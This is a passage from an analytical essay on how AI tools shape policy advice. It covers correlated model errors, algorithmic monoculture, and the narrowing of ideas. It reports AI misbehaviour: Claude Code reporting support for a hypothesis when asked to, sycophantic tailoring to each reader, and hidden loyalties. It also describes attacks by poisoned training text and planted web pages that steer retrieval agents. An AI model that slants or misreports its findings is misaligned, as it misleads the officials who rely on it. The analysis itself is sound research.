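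The objection also affects the decision whether to check. On strategic questions the official does not know *p*, because nobody has marked enough answers to estimate it, and *c* is high because a proper check means redoing the analysis. She will therefore base her estimate of *p* on other evidence. She may have watched the same tool repair a spreadsheet and condense a statute without a mistake, and language models' wide range can create what Ibrahim and colleagues call an illusion of universal competence. She then extends the trust she formed on tasks with quick feedback to tasks that lack it.

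Finnveden proposes ways to create feedback where it is lacking. Developers could have AI generate large numbers of forecasting questions and score the answers as events unfold. They could train a capable model only on old data and ask it to predict events that have since happened, which would test long-range forecasts without a long wait. They could also run experiments on which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth. These methods would help with predictions in a brief, such as whether a foreign parliament will ratify an agreement by June. They would help less with deciding what to ask that government for, which also depends on what the minister values.

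Human strategists lack feedback too, and a minister rarely finds out whether an adviser's favourite plan was better than the one he rejected. So the lack of feedback does not prove that AI advice on strategy is worse than human advice, but it does make a tool's good record on other tasks poor evidence that its strategic advice is better. The official can reasonably let the tool find every mention of customs delays in her twelve documents, because she can check a sample of the results in minutes and will soon learn if it misses any. But she could not learn from any number of accurate summaries how often its rankings of the barriers are wrong.

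## How shared tools make judgements converge

An official who cannot judge a tool's rankings from its track record can still check whether other people reach the same conclusion, as ministers do when several departments advise on one question. The departments' agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose three departments each predict whether a foreign parliament will ratify an agreement by June, and each is right 80% of the time on questions of this kind. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. So when they agree, they are right more than 98% of the time (51.2 out of 52). If all three instead ask the same tool and pass on its answer, the minister still receives three matching papers, but they are right only 80% of the time.

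### Why independent errors cancel

The same thing happens with numerical estimates, such as what a tariff would cost exporters. Let *e*₁ to *e*ₙ be the errors of N sources. Suppose each source's errors average zero over many questions, all sources have the same error variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two sources have a correlation of ρ, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones.

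The error of the average estimate is the sum of the errors divided by N. Squaring that sum produces N terms containing one source's squared error, which average σ², and N(N − 1) terms that multiply the errors of two different sources, which average ρσ². Therefore

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With ρ = 0 this is σ²/N, which shrinks towards zero as sources are added, because one source's overestimate tends to offset another's underestimate. With any positive ρ, the part ρσ² remains however large N becomes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) writes equally correlated errors as √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ, where U is the same for every model and ξ is each model's own noise. The ρσ² remains because averaging removes the noise but leaves U unchanged.

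The effective number of sources is the number of fully independent sources that would be as informative. Setting σ²/N_eff equal to the variance above gives

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For three models with an error correlation of 0.77, the effective number is 3/2.54, or about 1.2. For three sources with a correlation of 0.2, it is 3/1.4, or about 2.1. As more sources are added, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1 divided by the correlation.

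| Sources consulted | Effective number at ρ = 0.2 | Effective number at ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 1.3 |

The typical error is the square root of the variance. Averaging three sources cuts it by 42% if they are independent, 32% if ρ = 0.2 and 8% if ρ = 0.77. Both formulas also assume that errors average zero. If every source overestimates the cost of the tariff by 10%, their average will too.

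Models built by separate teams made similar errors before officials had chatbots. During the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined COVID-19 forecasts from 28 models. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), some of these models' errors correlated at more than 0.95, so the 28 models formed only a few distinct families.

### When each user gains and the group loses

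Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared tool can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own assessor, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

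In an invented example of how this goes wrong, one of three candidates is excellent and the other two are useless. A firm's own assessor ranks them correctly half the time and randomly the other half. The algorithm ranks them correctly 70% of the time and randomly the other 30%. Because a random order puts the excellent candidate first one time in three, the assessor's first choice is right 67% of the time and the algorithm's 80%.

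| Who uses the algorithm | Chance that a firm using it hires her | Chance that a firm not using it hires her | Chance that either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | – | 46% | 92% |
| One firm | 54% | 41% | 95% |
| Both firms | 45% | – | 90% |

A firm has a better chance with the algorithm whether its rival goes without it (54% against 46%) or uses it (45% against 41%), so both firms adopt it. They then do slightly worse, individually and together, than if neither had used it. The loss comes from the second firm's choice. When the algorithm's first choice is useless, the second firm, using the same faulty list, finds the excellent candidate half the time, whereas a separate assessor would find her three times in four. The pair would do best if only one firm used the algorithm, but the other would then have a 41% chance, the lowest in the table.

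Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem has two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must on average be better than the second candidate on the same list, so the second firm to choose does better with a fresh ranking than with the next name on the old one. Second, that firm must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though they would together hire better people without it. The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey longer.

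The theorem doesn't cover every more accurate algorithm. In the example, an algorithm that ranks correctly more than 75% of the time leaves the pair better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much a hiring market can lose in this way and concludes that the risk to overall welfare in that market does not seem grave. It leaves other models of monoculture open.

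The hiring model assumes rivals competing for one candidate, so it fits two departments advising the same minister poorly. It fits research better, where two groups may ask the same AI tool which problem is the most promising and the slower group then takes the next one on the list. But departments can suffer a similar loss when someone pools their advice. Suppose estimates by officials in different departments typically miss by 14 points, with an error correlation of 0.2, and a tool's estimates typically miss by 10. Each official would be more accurate using the tool. Yet the average of three officials' own estimates typically misses by about 9.6 points, while the average of three copies of the tool's estimate still misses by 10. If there were only two officials, the tool would be more accurate than the average of their own estimates.

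Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested the hiring argument on real models. They had 20 language models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, rated 450 of the pairs by hand, and simulated labour markets in which firms hired on the models' ratings. Of the markets that used language models, the one where every firm used the same model was worst at placing the best candidates, as the theory predicts. Firms did best when each used one of the latest models. These models' mistakes are more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

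Candidates who received offers did better when all firms used one model, because several firms wanted them and they could choose between offers, but others were shut out. When 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of candidates, and each used a language model picked at random, about 20% of candidates got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked candidates at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the excluded candidates were no doubt poor fits for the job, but when all firms use the same model, no other firm is left that might notice the suitable ones.

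### Agreeing on the truth and agreeing on an error

People who use a better tool will agree more often because more of them are right. Good advice is meant to bring people to the same correct view, so growing agreement among officials is not by itself a problem.

The three departments described earlier are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, so a minister who follows the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they all switch to one tool that is right 95% of the time, the minister is wrong 5% of the time. But the independent departments disagree in 48% of cases, which gives the minister a reason to look harder, and they are unanimous and wrong in only 0.8%. With the shared tool, every error is unanimous, so the minister makes about half as many mistakes overall but meets an uncontested one about six times as often.

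Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the minister does with dissent. Independence achieves very little if nobody follows up the dissent, but if it leads someone to find the error, the departments could end up more accurate than the tool. The benefit would be largest for decisions that are hard to reverse.

Statistics that count agreement combine agreement on right answers with agreement on wrong ones. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five language models judged whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. From the spread of their votes, the researchers estimated a correlation of about 0.52 between the models' answers and an effective number of 1.6 independent models. If all five had been right about every package, their votes would have matched perfectly, and the same calculation would have given an effective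 number of one.

Kim and colleagues avoided this by measuring how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Two models choosing among the wrong options at random would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

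Models from the same company, or built on the same underlying architecture, shared more mistakes. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which made up about 22% of the whole set. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher average than Kim and colleagues found. On its legal questions, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

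Given these rates, a user who takes a question to a second model cannot count on a different answer when the first was wrong. Since the more accurate models agree more often in their errors, this may not improve as models do. The rates don't show that the models share a defect of their own, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, just as many students who have never met choose the same wrong option on a trick exam question. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, and they did not test people on the same questions.

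### Three models and 568 forecasts

Researchers can score forecasts on the kind of open questions a minister asks, because events eventually show the answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) took 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all settled between 2019 and 2025 and each forecast by at least 20 people. Spiro gave every question with its background text to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked each model for a probability.

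A model's error on a question is the probability it gave to yes minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and Gemini's correlated with theirs at 0.75 and 0.74, for a mean of 0.77. All three models also leaned towards yes by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise" and puts their effective number at about 1.3. At this correlation, however, 1.3 is the upper limit for an unlimited number of models, and the formula gives 1.2 for three.

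Spiro tested the models in 2025, so their training data may have included some of the answers. He flagged 154 questions that all three answered correctly with extreme confidence. Without these, the mean correlation was 0.78, so leaked answers do not explain the correlation. However, the filter also removes questions that the models got right without a leak, which makes them look less accurate than they were.

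The people on Metaculus were much more accurate than the AI models. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. The site's combined forecast scored 0.084, and the best model, Claude, scored 0.161.

### What the 0.77 includes

Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, a range he took from a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. He did not measure how closely people's forecasts correlate on these questions. The comparison matters because his measure gives high correlations even between forecasters who share no bias.

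Two forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even if neither has copied the other or made an avoidable mistake. If two people each put the chance of heads at about 50%, give or take ten points, and their deviations are unrelated, both will be about 50 points too low when the coin lands heads and about 50 points too high when it lands tails. Their errors correlate at 0.96. This happens because they share an outcome that nobody could foresee, and political events are often unforeseeable too.

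Spiro's own figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the 0.77 arises in this way. Let the crowd's score of 0.084 stand for the error that no forecaster could have avoided. The three models' scores average 0.175. If everything above 0.084 were each model's own unrelated mistake, their errors would still correlate at 0.084/0.175 = 0.48. The observed figure is well above that, so the models probably do share avoidable mistakes. Removing the unavoidable part leaves a correlation of

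(0.77 × 0.175 − 0.084) / (0.175 − 0.084) = 0.56

and at 0.56 three models are worth about 1.4 independent ones. This is crude, since it treats the crowd as having made the best possible forecasts and counts the models' common lean towards yes as part of their variance. Part of the remainder is also common ignorance, because the models saw only a title and some background while people on the site could follow the news. Two people forecasting the same 568 questions would share the unavoidable part as well. Until someone measures them, nobody knows how much more alike the models are than human forecasters.

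A few extreme questions can also inflate the measure. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, but it fell to between 0.60 and 0.69 when the researchers limited the weight of the most extreme items. That raises the effective number of independent models among the 15 only from 1.2 to about 1.5. The researchers also checked their answer key, because a mistake in it makes every correct model look wrong in the same direction. They flagged 5.5% of the items, too few to explain the correlation.

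The models in Spiro's study are old. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) examined newer models' predictions on yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus contest for AI forecasters. Many of the leading models made highly correlated predictions, though xAI's Grok 4 differed more from the rest. Accurate models should make similar predictions, so this is weaker evidence about errors than Spiro's figure, but it suggests that newer models from different companies are still similar.

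### Whether human forecasters followed the models

Shared mistakes in models do harm only if people take them over, and Spiro looked for this in two ways.

His first test used 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each, he compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20 between its movement and the direction of those answers. But forecasters also learn as events unfold, which can move them the same way because the models' answers tend to point towards the truth. When Spiro allowed for movement towards the actual outcome, the crowd's separate movement towards the models' answers was about 2% of the distance (0.023), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The crowd's forecasts also did not become less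 varied.

This null result is weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the data are consistent with no influence and with a pull of up to about 7% of the way towards the models' answers. If the true effect was as large as the estimate, the test had a 23% chance of detecting it, and Spiro calculates that an adequate test would need about 500 such questions. The test also covered only about the first two months after the release, and it measured the pull using answers from models that did not exist in February 2023, so a forecaster who copied the original ChatGPT might have moved in another direction.

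In the second test, Spiro sorted questions into five subjects, such as health and technology, and compared the crowd's overestimates and underestimates in each with the models'. If people were absorbing the models' biases, the two patterns should have grown more alike. Before ChatGPT they correlated at 0.87, and afterwards at −0.28. In technology, the crowd had overestimated the chance of yes by 25 points, exactly as the models did, but later underestimated it by 8. The reversal in correlation was not statistically significant in Spiro's own check and may be noise, since the test covered only five subjects and about 60 questions from the later period.

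He finds the earlier similarity more interesting because people made those forecasts before they could consult a chatbot. The models probably learned the bias from human writing. If so, an official who uses a model to test her hunch may get the common hunch back, stated with more authority. This is a plausible reading of the 0.87 correlation, but that correlation rests on only five data points and also falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

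Metaculus regulars are also unlikely to follow a chatbot, because they outperform it and the site scores them for accuracy. Ministers' staff may be more willing to. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a 2026 survey, describes a preregistered experiment in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had told it to be overconfident. So a model's advice can change people's forecasts. The experiment did not isolate why accuracy improved, and individual gains do not show what happens to a group whose members all consult the same assistant.

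### Open-ended questions

Many questions decision-makers ask AI tools have no single right answer. Wildberger, the German minister who asks a chatbot to add two or three ideas to his own, needs variety more than accuracy. For such questions, researchers cannot count shared mistakes, so they measure how similar the answers are.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. They compared answers by the cosine measure that Redbox used for its passages. The average similarity between different models' answers to the same request was 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the same Chinese family produced exactly the same sentence. In the best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and described the answers as falling into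 two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined these results, partly with the original data. They found the river in 90% of the answers, the weaver in about 3%, and many other images even less often. Of the twelve subjects they tried, time also drew some of the least varied answers.

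Their more important objection concerns the baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, though the current version of their paper says this is only a reference for the scale. Two answers to one request will always be closer than that, because they share a subject, a length and a tone. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of such pairs passed 0.8, which the original study treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remained.

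Neither study compares the models' answers with people's. People have called time a river since Heraclitus, so the models may only be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that most of those they received came from language models. There is some evidence of a difference on creative tasks, where Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that models' answers were much more alike than people's. It is therefore plausible that models offer a narrower range of ideas than people, but how much narrower is unknown, and none of these studies measured whether readers' own ideas narrowed.

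### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

Scientific research is the best place to look for narrowing in practice, because scientists leave a public record of what they chose to work on. Studies of that record disagree, mostly because they compare different things.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. They used a language model to identify about 311,000 that applied AI methods, and placed papers on a map where similar work lies close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less ground than batches of other papers, and this held in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's result,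 there was an individual gain and a collective loss, although this does not prove that the same mechanism was at work. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to AI methods drawing scientists to questions for which large datasets already exist.

Their AI papers make up 0.75% of the total, and most use older techniques such as image recognition. A biologist can use a neural network to classify cells without asking a chatbot what to study. Two later studies cover science as a whole after chatbots arrived.

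In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the vocabulary of randomly paired papers overlapped in 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. In physics and mathematics the variety of topics did not change. In computer science it fell steadily, but the decline began well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. In health and life sciences it appeared to fall faster after 2022, as the theory predicts, but most of that decline came from standard passages about licences, data and authors' roles, which journals had begun to require. When the researchers removed 105 such phrases, the trends were nearly flat.

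Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found scientists branching out rather than converging. Of the 775,323 scientists they followed, mainly in biomedicine, 30.4% published in a field that was new to them in 2022 and 35.5% did in 2025, well above the earlier trend. Papers also became less concentrated on a few topics. Scientists whose prose bore more signs of AI writing explored more, but they had already done so before 2023, so the tools may have attracted people who were already exploring as well as encouraging them to explore. Zheng and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the change. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) likewise finds that papers adopting AI tend to be more novel and more cited, though the results depend on how researchers adopt it.

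These studies offer little evidence that chatbots have already narrowed science. But a paper published in 2025 may reflect a topic chosen years earlier, and a scientist who enters a new field can still end up with the same few questions that the model suggested to everyone else. None of the studies recorded what scientists asked a model or what it suggested.

An experiment with AI coding agents, models that write and run their own analyses, shows more directly what happens when many people delegate the same question. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) reused a project in which 73 teams of researchers had tested, on identical data, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates had ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh and colleagues ran two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's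 Codex, 20 times each on the same task.

Shared tools do not always produce uniform work, as the 20 runs of a single agent varied widely. Twenty randomly drawn human teams had tried 342 statistical models between them. Codex's runs produced 359, with about as much variety of method as the human teams, while Claude Code's produced 1,058. For both agents and humans, the most common finding was an effect indistinguishable from zero. On four of the seven outcomes, including attitudes to jobs and unemployment, the agents' estimates were spread much like the humans'.

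The exception was a combined scale of support for social policy, where a shared habit would be expected to appear. Both agents departed from the human teams on it in the same way. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the agents built the scale from a more uniform set of questions, whereas the human teams chose theirs according to differing theories. Two agents from competing companies made the same choice, and a reader of either report would probably not notice it. The choice may even be a good one, but nobody can check it because the true effect of immigration on these attitudes is unknown.

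When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it reported support rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. Officials in two departments who want different answers could therefore get opposite conclusions from the same model and think that two independent analyses had disagreed.

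## How a slant enters the advice, and how far it moves readers

In the immigration experiment, an instruction from the user was enough to change what Claude Code reported. A slant can also enter earlier, through the writers of the training text, the company that tunes the model, a government that sets conditions for buying it, or anyone who can edit a web page the tool retrieves. Someone with access to the training could also secretly train the model to favour a particular person or group.

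### Training text

Anyone who supplies enough of a language model's training text can influence the model. The developer chooses the text, but publishers, governments and hobbyists write it, and some may do so to change what the model says. Someone reading the model's answers would notice nothing odd, because a false claim learned in training comes without a citation and reads as smoothly as a true one.

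*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) tests whether planted falsehoods change a model's later choices as well as its factual answers. The researchers trained openly available models on false statements about cities and trained control copies on true ones. They gave each model 300 boards of cards to choose from, each with one card that matched the falsehood. Google's Gemma repeated the planted answer to 11 of 12 direct questions, but it chose the matching card on only 26 boards, compared with 8 for its control. Meta's Llama repeated the planted answer to 1 of the 12 questions and chose the matching card on 3 boards, compared with 2 for its control.

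So a model can repeat a falsehood almost every time someone asks about it and still seldom act on it. The false training also did more to make Gemma's choices worse in general than to steer them toward the planted card. Gemma switched from the right card to the planted one on 19 boards and to another wrong card on 60. This is mildly reassuring about planted facts, but a slant that runs through much of the training text may affect a model's choices more, and choosing cards is very different from advising on trade policy.

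### The developer's instructions

After initial training, a company tunes its model by rewarding the kinds of answer it prefers. It then attaches written instructions, called a system prompt, to every conversation. One employee can edit a system prompt in minutes, and in most products users cannot read it. An official who asks for a summary of press reaction to a trade deal will therefore usually see the summary but not the instructions the model was given.

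Musk's Grok is the best-documented case, because xAI lets users read its instructions. In February 2025 users found a line telling Grok to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change (Fortune, 2025) and blamed an employee who had added the line without asking anyone. xAI removed it after users pointed it out.

The changes in July 2025 were company policy. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. According to PolitiFact, xAI added instructions that weekend telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that within days users were complaining of a renewed tilt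 to the right.

The New York Times compared Grok's answers to political questions across versions. According to The Decoder's summary, by 11 July the answers had moved further right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. The Times took this as a sign that Musk could control little through instructions alone. The remaining left lean presumably came from the training text or the tuning, which take much longer to change than instructions.

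The American defence secretary has promised to put Grok, among other models, on the Pentagon's networks. The military's version may have different instructions from the public one, and an officer reading its summaries could not easily find out whether it does.

### Conditions set by a government

A government can require in its contracts that the AI tools it buys have a particular slant, or none. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It gives examples of slant in existing models, including one model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but accepted the same request for other races. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has a duty not to buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

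The order sets two conditions, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs, though national security systems can be exempt. The White House budget office (OMB) implemented the order on 11 December 2025 with the memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The Washington Examiner reported in *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* that companies seeking federal contracts must measure and disclose their models' political bias. Agencies also had to review existing contracts, and Government Executive (2025) gave 11 March 2026 as the deadline for updating their internal rules. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) applied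 the memorandum in a letter about its own purchases.

Some of these requirements would improve a briefing tool. For example, the memorandum requires models to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which most ministers would want. The dispute is over who decides what counts as neutral. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal and policy institute in New York, objected that the order makes companies follow an agency's own definition of truth-seeking and neutrality, and predicted that it would promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

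A slant can enter without anyone rewriting a prompt, because a company that hopes for a federal contract has a reason to avoid any answer that an official might call ideological. Its competitors have the same reason, and if they all adjusted in the same direction, an agency could not escape the slant by changing supplier. A before-and-after test like the one the Times ran on Grok would show whether the models sold to government have shifted. The exemption for national security also matters, since some of the most consequential briefings are about war and intelligence.

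A state can also influence the models that companies build under its laws. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, recounts an experiment in which Germani and Spitale asked four AI systems to rate their agreement with various policy statements. Agreement fell when the researchers attributed a statement to "a person from China", and fell most in a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one example, a statement supporting Taiwan's independence received 85% agreement without a source and 0% when attributed to a Chinese person. The written explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the government's position. This may reflect a state's rules or only a crude guess about what Chinese people think, and the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

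### Planted web pages

Many tools search for documents before they answer, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Anyone who can edit or comment on a page that a tool may find can try to influence the answer. The reader sees a normal citation, which links to a real page that supports the sentence.

Cornell Tech researchers tested how little text it takes to slant an AI's advice. According to Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend*, they added short, Reddit-style comments recommending invented products and services to public pages. When AI agents that write cited research reports retrieved one altered page, the invented product or service appeared in 38% to 51% of the reports. When they retrieved several, it appeared in 62%. These rates apply only when an agent retrieves an altered page, so an attacker must first get the page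 retrieved. That is easiest on obscure subjects, which officials often look up, because few pages compete.

States are already trying to slant what AI models say. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller describes research he led at Demos, a British think tank, which found that five leading models referred favourably to a sanctioned Russian influence operation. Of the two versions of Redbox, the trade department's was more exposed to this kind of tampering because it could search Wikipedia, which anyone can edit.

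The tone of an AI tool's answer does not warn readers that its sources are misleading. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 in which a rising share of the retrieved text was misleading. Accuracy fell steadily, more sharply for Llama, while the models' apparent confidence in their answers rose. An official who checked only the claims a tool hedged would therefore miss errors it stated confidently.

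### Hidden loyalties

The people best placed to build a secret loyalty into a model are those who control its training: a laboratory's leaders, a few of its engineers, a government with power over the company, or an intruder. Outsiders cannot read such a loyalty as they can read Grok's instructions, because it exists only in the billions of numbers that make up the model. The model would serve its patron, whereas a misaligned system would pursue aims of its own. It would seem a good adviser to its readers, and would slant its advice only when the patron's interests were at stake.

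In the closest public case, xAI's new model, Grok 4, sometimes repeated Musk's views, though this was not secret and, according to the company, not intended. xAI explained in July 2025 that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then, to align itself with the company, searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Willison (2025) quotes the statement and the main correction, a new line in the instructions requiring answers to come from the model's "independent analysis". The behaviour was easy to discover because an ordinary question triggered it, whereas someone who wanted to hide it would confine it to rarer questions.

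A slant that affects few answers is hard to detect by testing. If a model is slanted on 1% of questions and an agency checks its answers to 50 questions chosen at random, the chance that none of the 50 is affected is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Even if one is, a single odd answer will look like an ordinary mistake. Testers who correctly guess the patron are much more likely to find the slant, because they can ask all 50 questions about that patron's business.

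### The user's own wording

Finally, users can introduce a slant themselves, usually without meaning to. AlgorithmWatch found that training materials for civil servants encourage this by advising them to add context to a request, such as the name of the minister who will read the answer.

To see what such context does, AlgorithmWatch wrote a prompt from an imaginary policy analyst preparing for a committee hearing in the German parliament. She had received two emails about AI regulation, the first from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD and the second from that of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty. The model had to draft a reply to each and assess which position the evidence supported better. In the reply to Esken, the evidence favoured strong regulation with medium confidence. In the reply to Merz,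 it favoured caution about sweeping regulation, also with medium confidence.

AlgorithmWatch presents this as the effect of switching the politician, but the politicians' stated views changed too. Esken's email said her office supported strong regulation, while Merz's said his office was worried about it. The prompt also told the model to be "maximally helpful to this recipient". The test therefore shows that a model can tailor its reading of the evidence to a recipient whose views it has been given, but not that it would do so from a name alone. An official who writes "the minister is sceptical of this" in her prompt is in much the same position as the analyst.

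In a second test, the model rated the strength of a short argument for keeping nuclear power in Switzerland on a scale from 0 to 1, and only the argument's named source changed. It scored 0.78 when attributed to the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, a university research centre, and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The second score was lower because the model's assessment treated the attribution as "highly implausible". AlgorithmWatch calls this coherence bias. Many people would react the other way and think an argument stronger if it had persuaded an opponent.

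The foundation had not made the argument, so doubt about its authenticity was justified. But the model should not have lowered the argument's score for that reason, since the case for nuclear power is equally strong whoever makes it. Loi, who ran the tests, thinks the model treated two separate questions, whether the attribution was authentic and how strong the argument was, as one. He does not think models should ignore sources, because a claim that goes against the speaker's own interests or position can deserve more trust. In one run the model reasoned this way, raising its score for a case for loosening Germany's limit on public debt from 0.65 to 0.75 when the case was attributed to a politician known for defending the limit. A brief that reports only a score would not show whether the source had raised or lowered it.

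AlgorithmWatch describes its tests as small-scale and does not claim to have found a universal pattern. It mentions cases where similar changes had no effect or where the model detected that it was being asked to support a presumption. The source tests were also small, with 26 runs on two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Each run normally included seven ratings in the same conversation, so an earlier score could influence a later one. In eight runs the ratings did not change.

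Loi followed up with a larger, preregistered study, whose plan he published before collecting the data. It produced 2,976 usable ratings from five chat models and one automated evaluator, with each rating in a separate request. He paired each source with each text, because a constant bias toward one source cannot explain a gap between the sources' ratings that changes from text to text. The clearest result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which rated two arguments about American AI policy under the names of CODEPINK, a left-wing anti-war group, and College Republicans.

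| Argument | As CODEPINK | As College Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.28 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.02 |

The source mattered a great deal for the national-security argument but hardly at all for the civil-rights one. So some newer models still show the effect, but GPT-4o, one of the two models in the small tests, stayed below Loi's threshold for a noticeable difference on every pair. Loi cautions that this does not mean the source had no effect. The study did not collect ratings without a source, so it is unclear whether the model marked CODEPINK down or College Republicans up.

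### Why flattery does not make everyone agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to want or believe. Unlike the shared errors described earlier, which give every user the same wrong answer, it narrows judgement by giving each user a version of the answer they already favour.

Take two ministers who disagree about whether strong AI regulation helps competition. One thinks it 60% likely and the other 40%. Each consults a tool that they believe is right 80% of the time. If the tool reports that regulation does help, Bayes' rule gives each minister a new probability of

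0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the old one. An honest tool gives both the same report, so the first minister moves to 86% and the second to 73%. They started 20 points apart and are now 13 apart, on the same side.

A sycophantic tool reports to the first that regulation helps and to the second that it does not. The first still moves to 86%, but the second falls to 14%, leaving them 71 points apart. Neither has learned anything, since the tool would have agreed with whatever they believed. Yet each updated correctly, given how reliable they thought the evidence was. If they compare notes, they will find that their analyses disagree, and each can reasonably suspect the other's.

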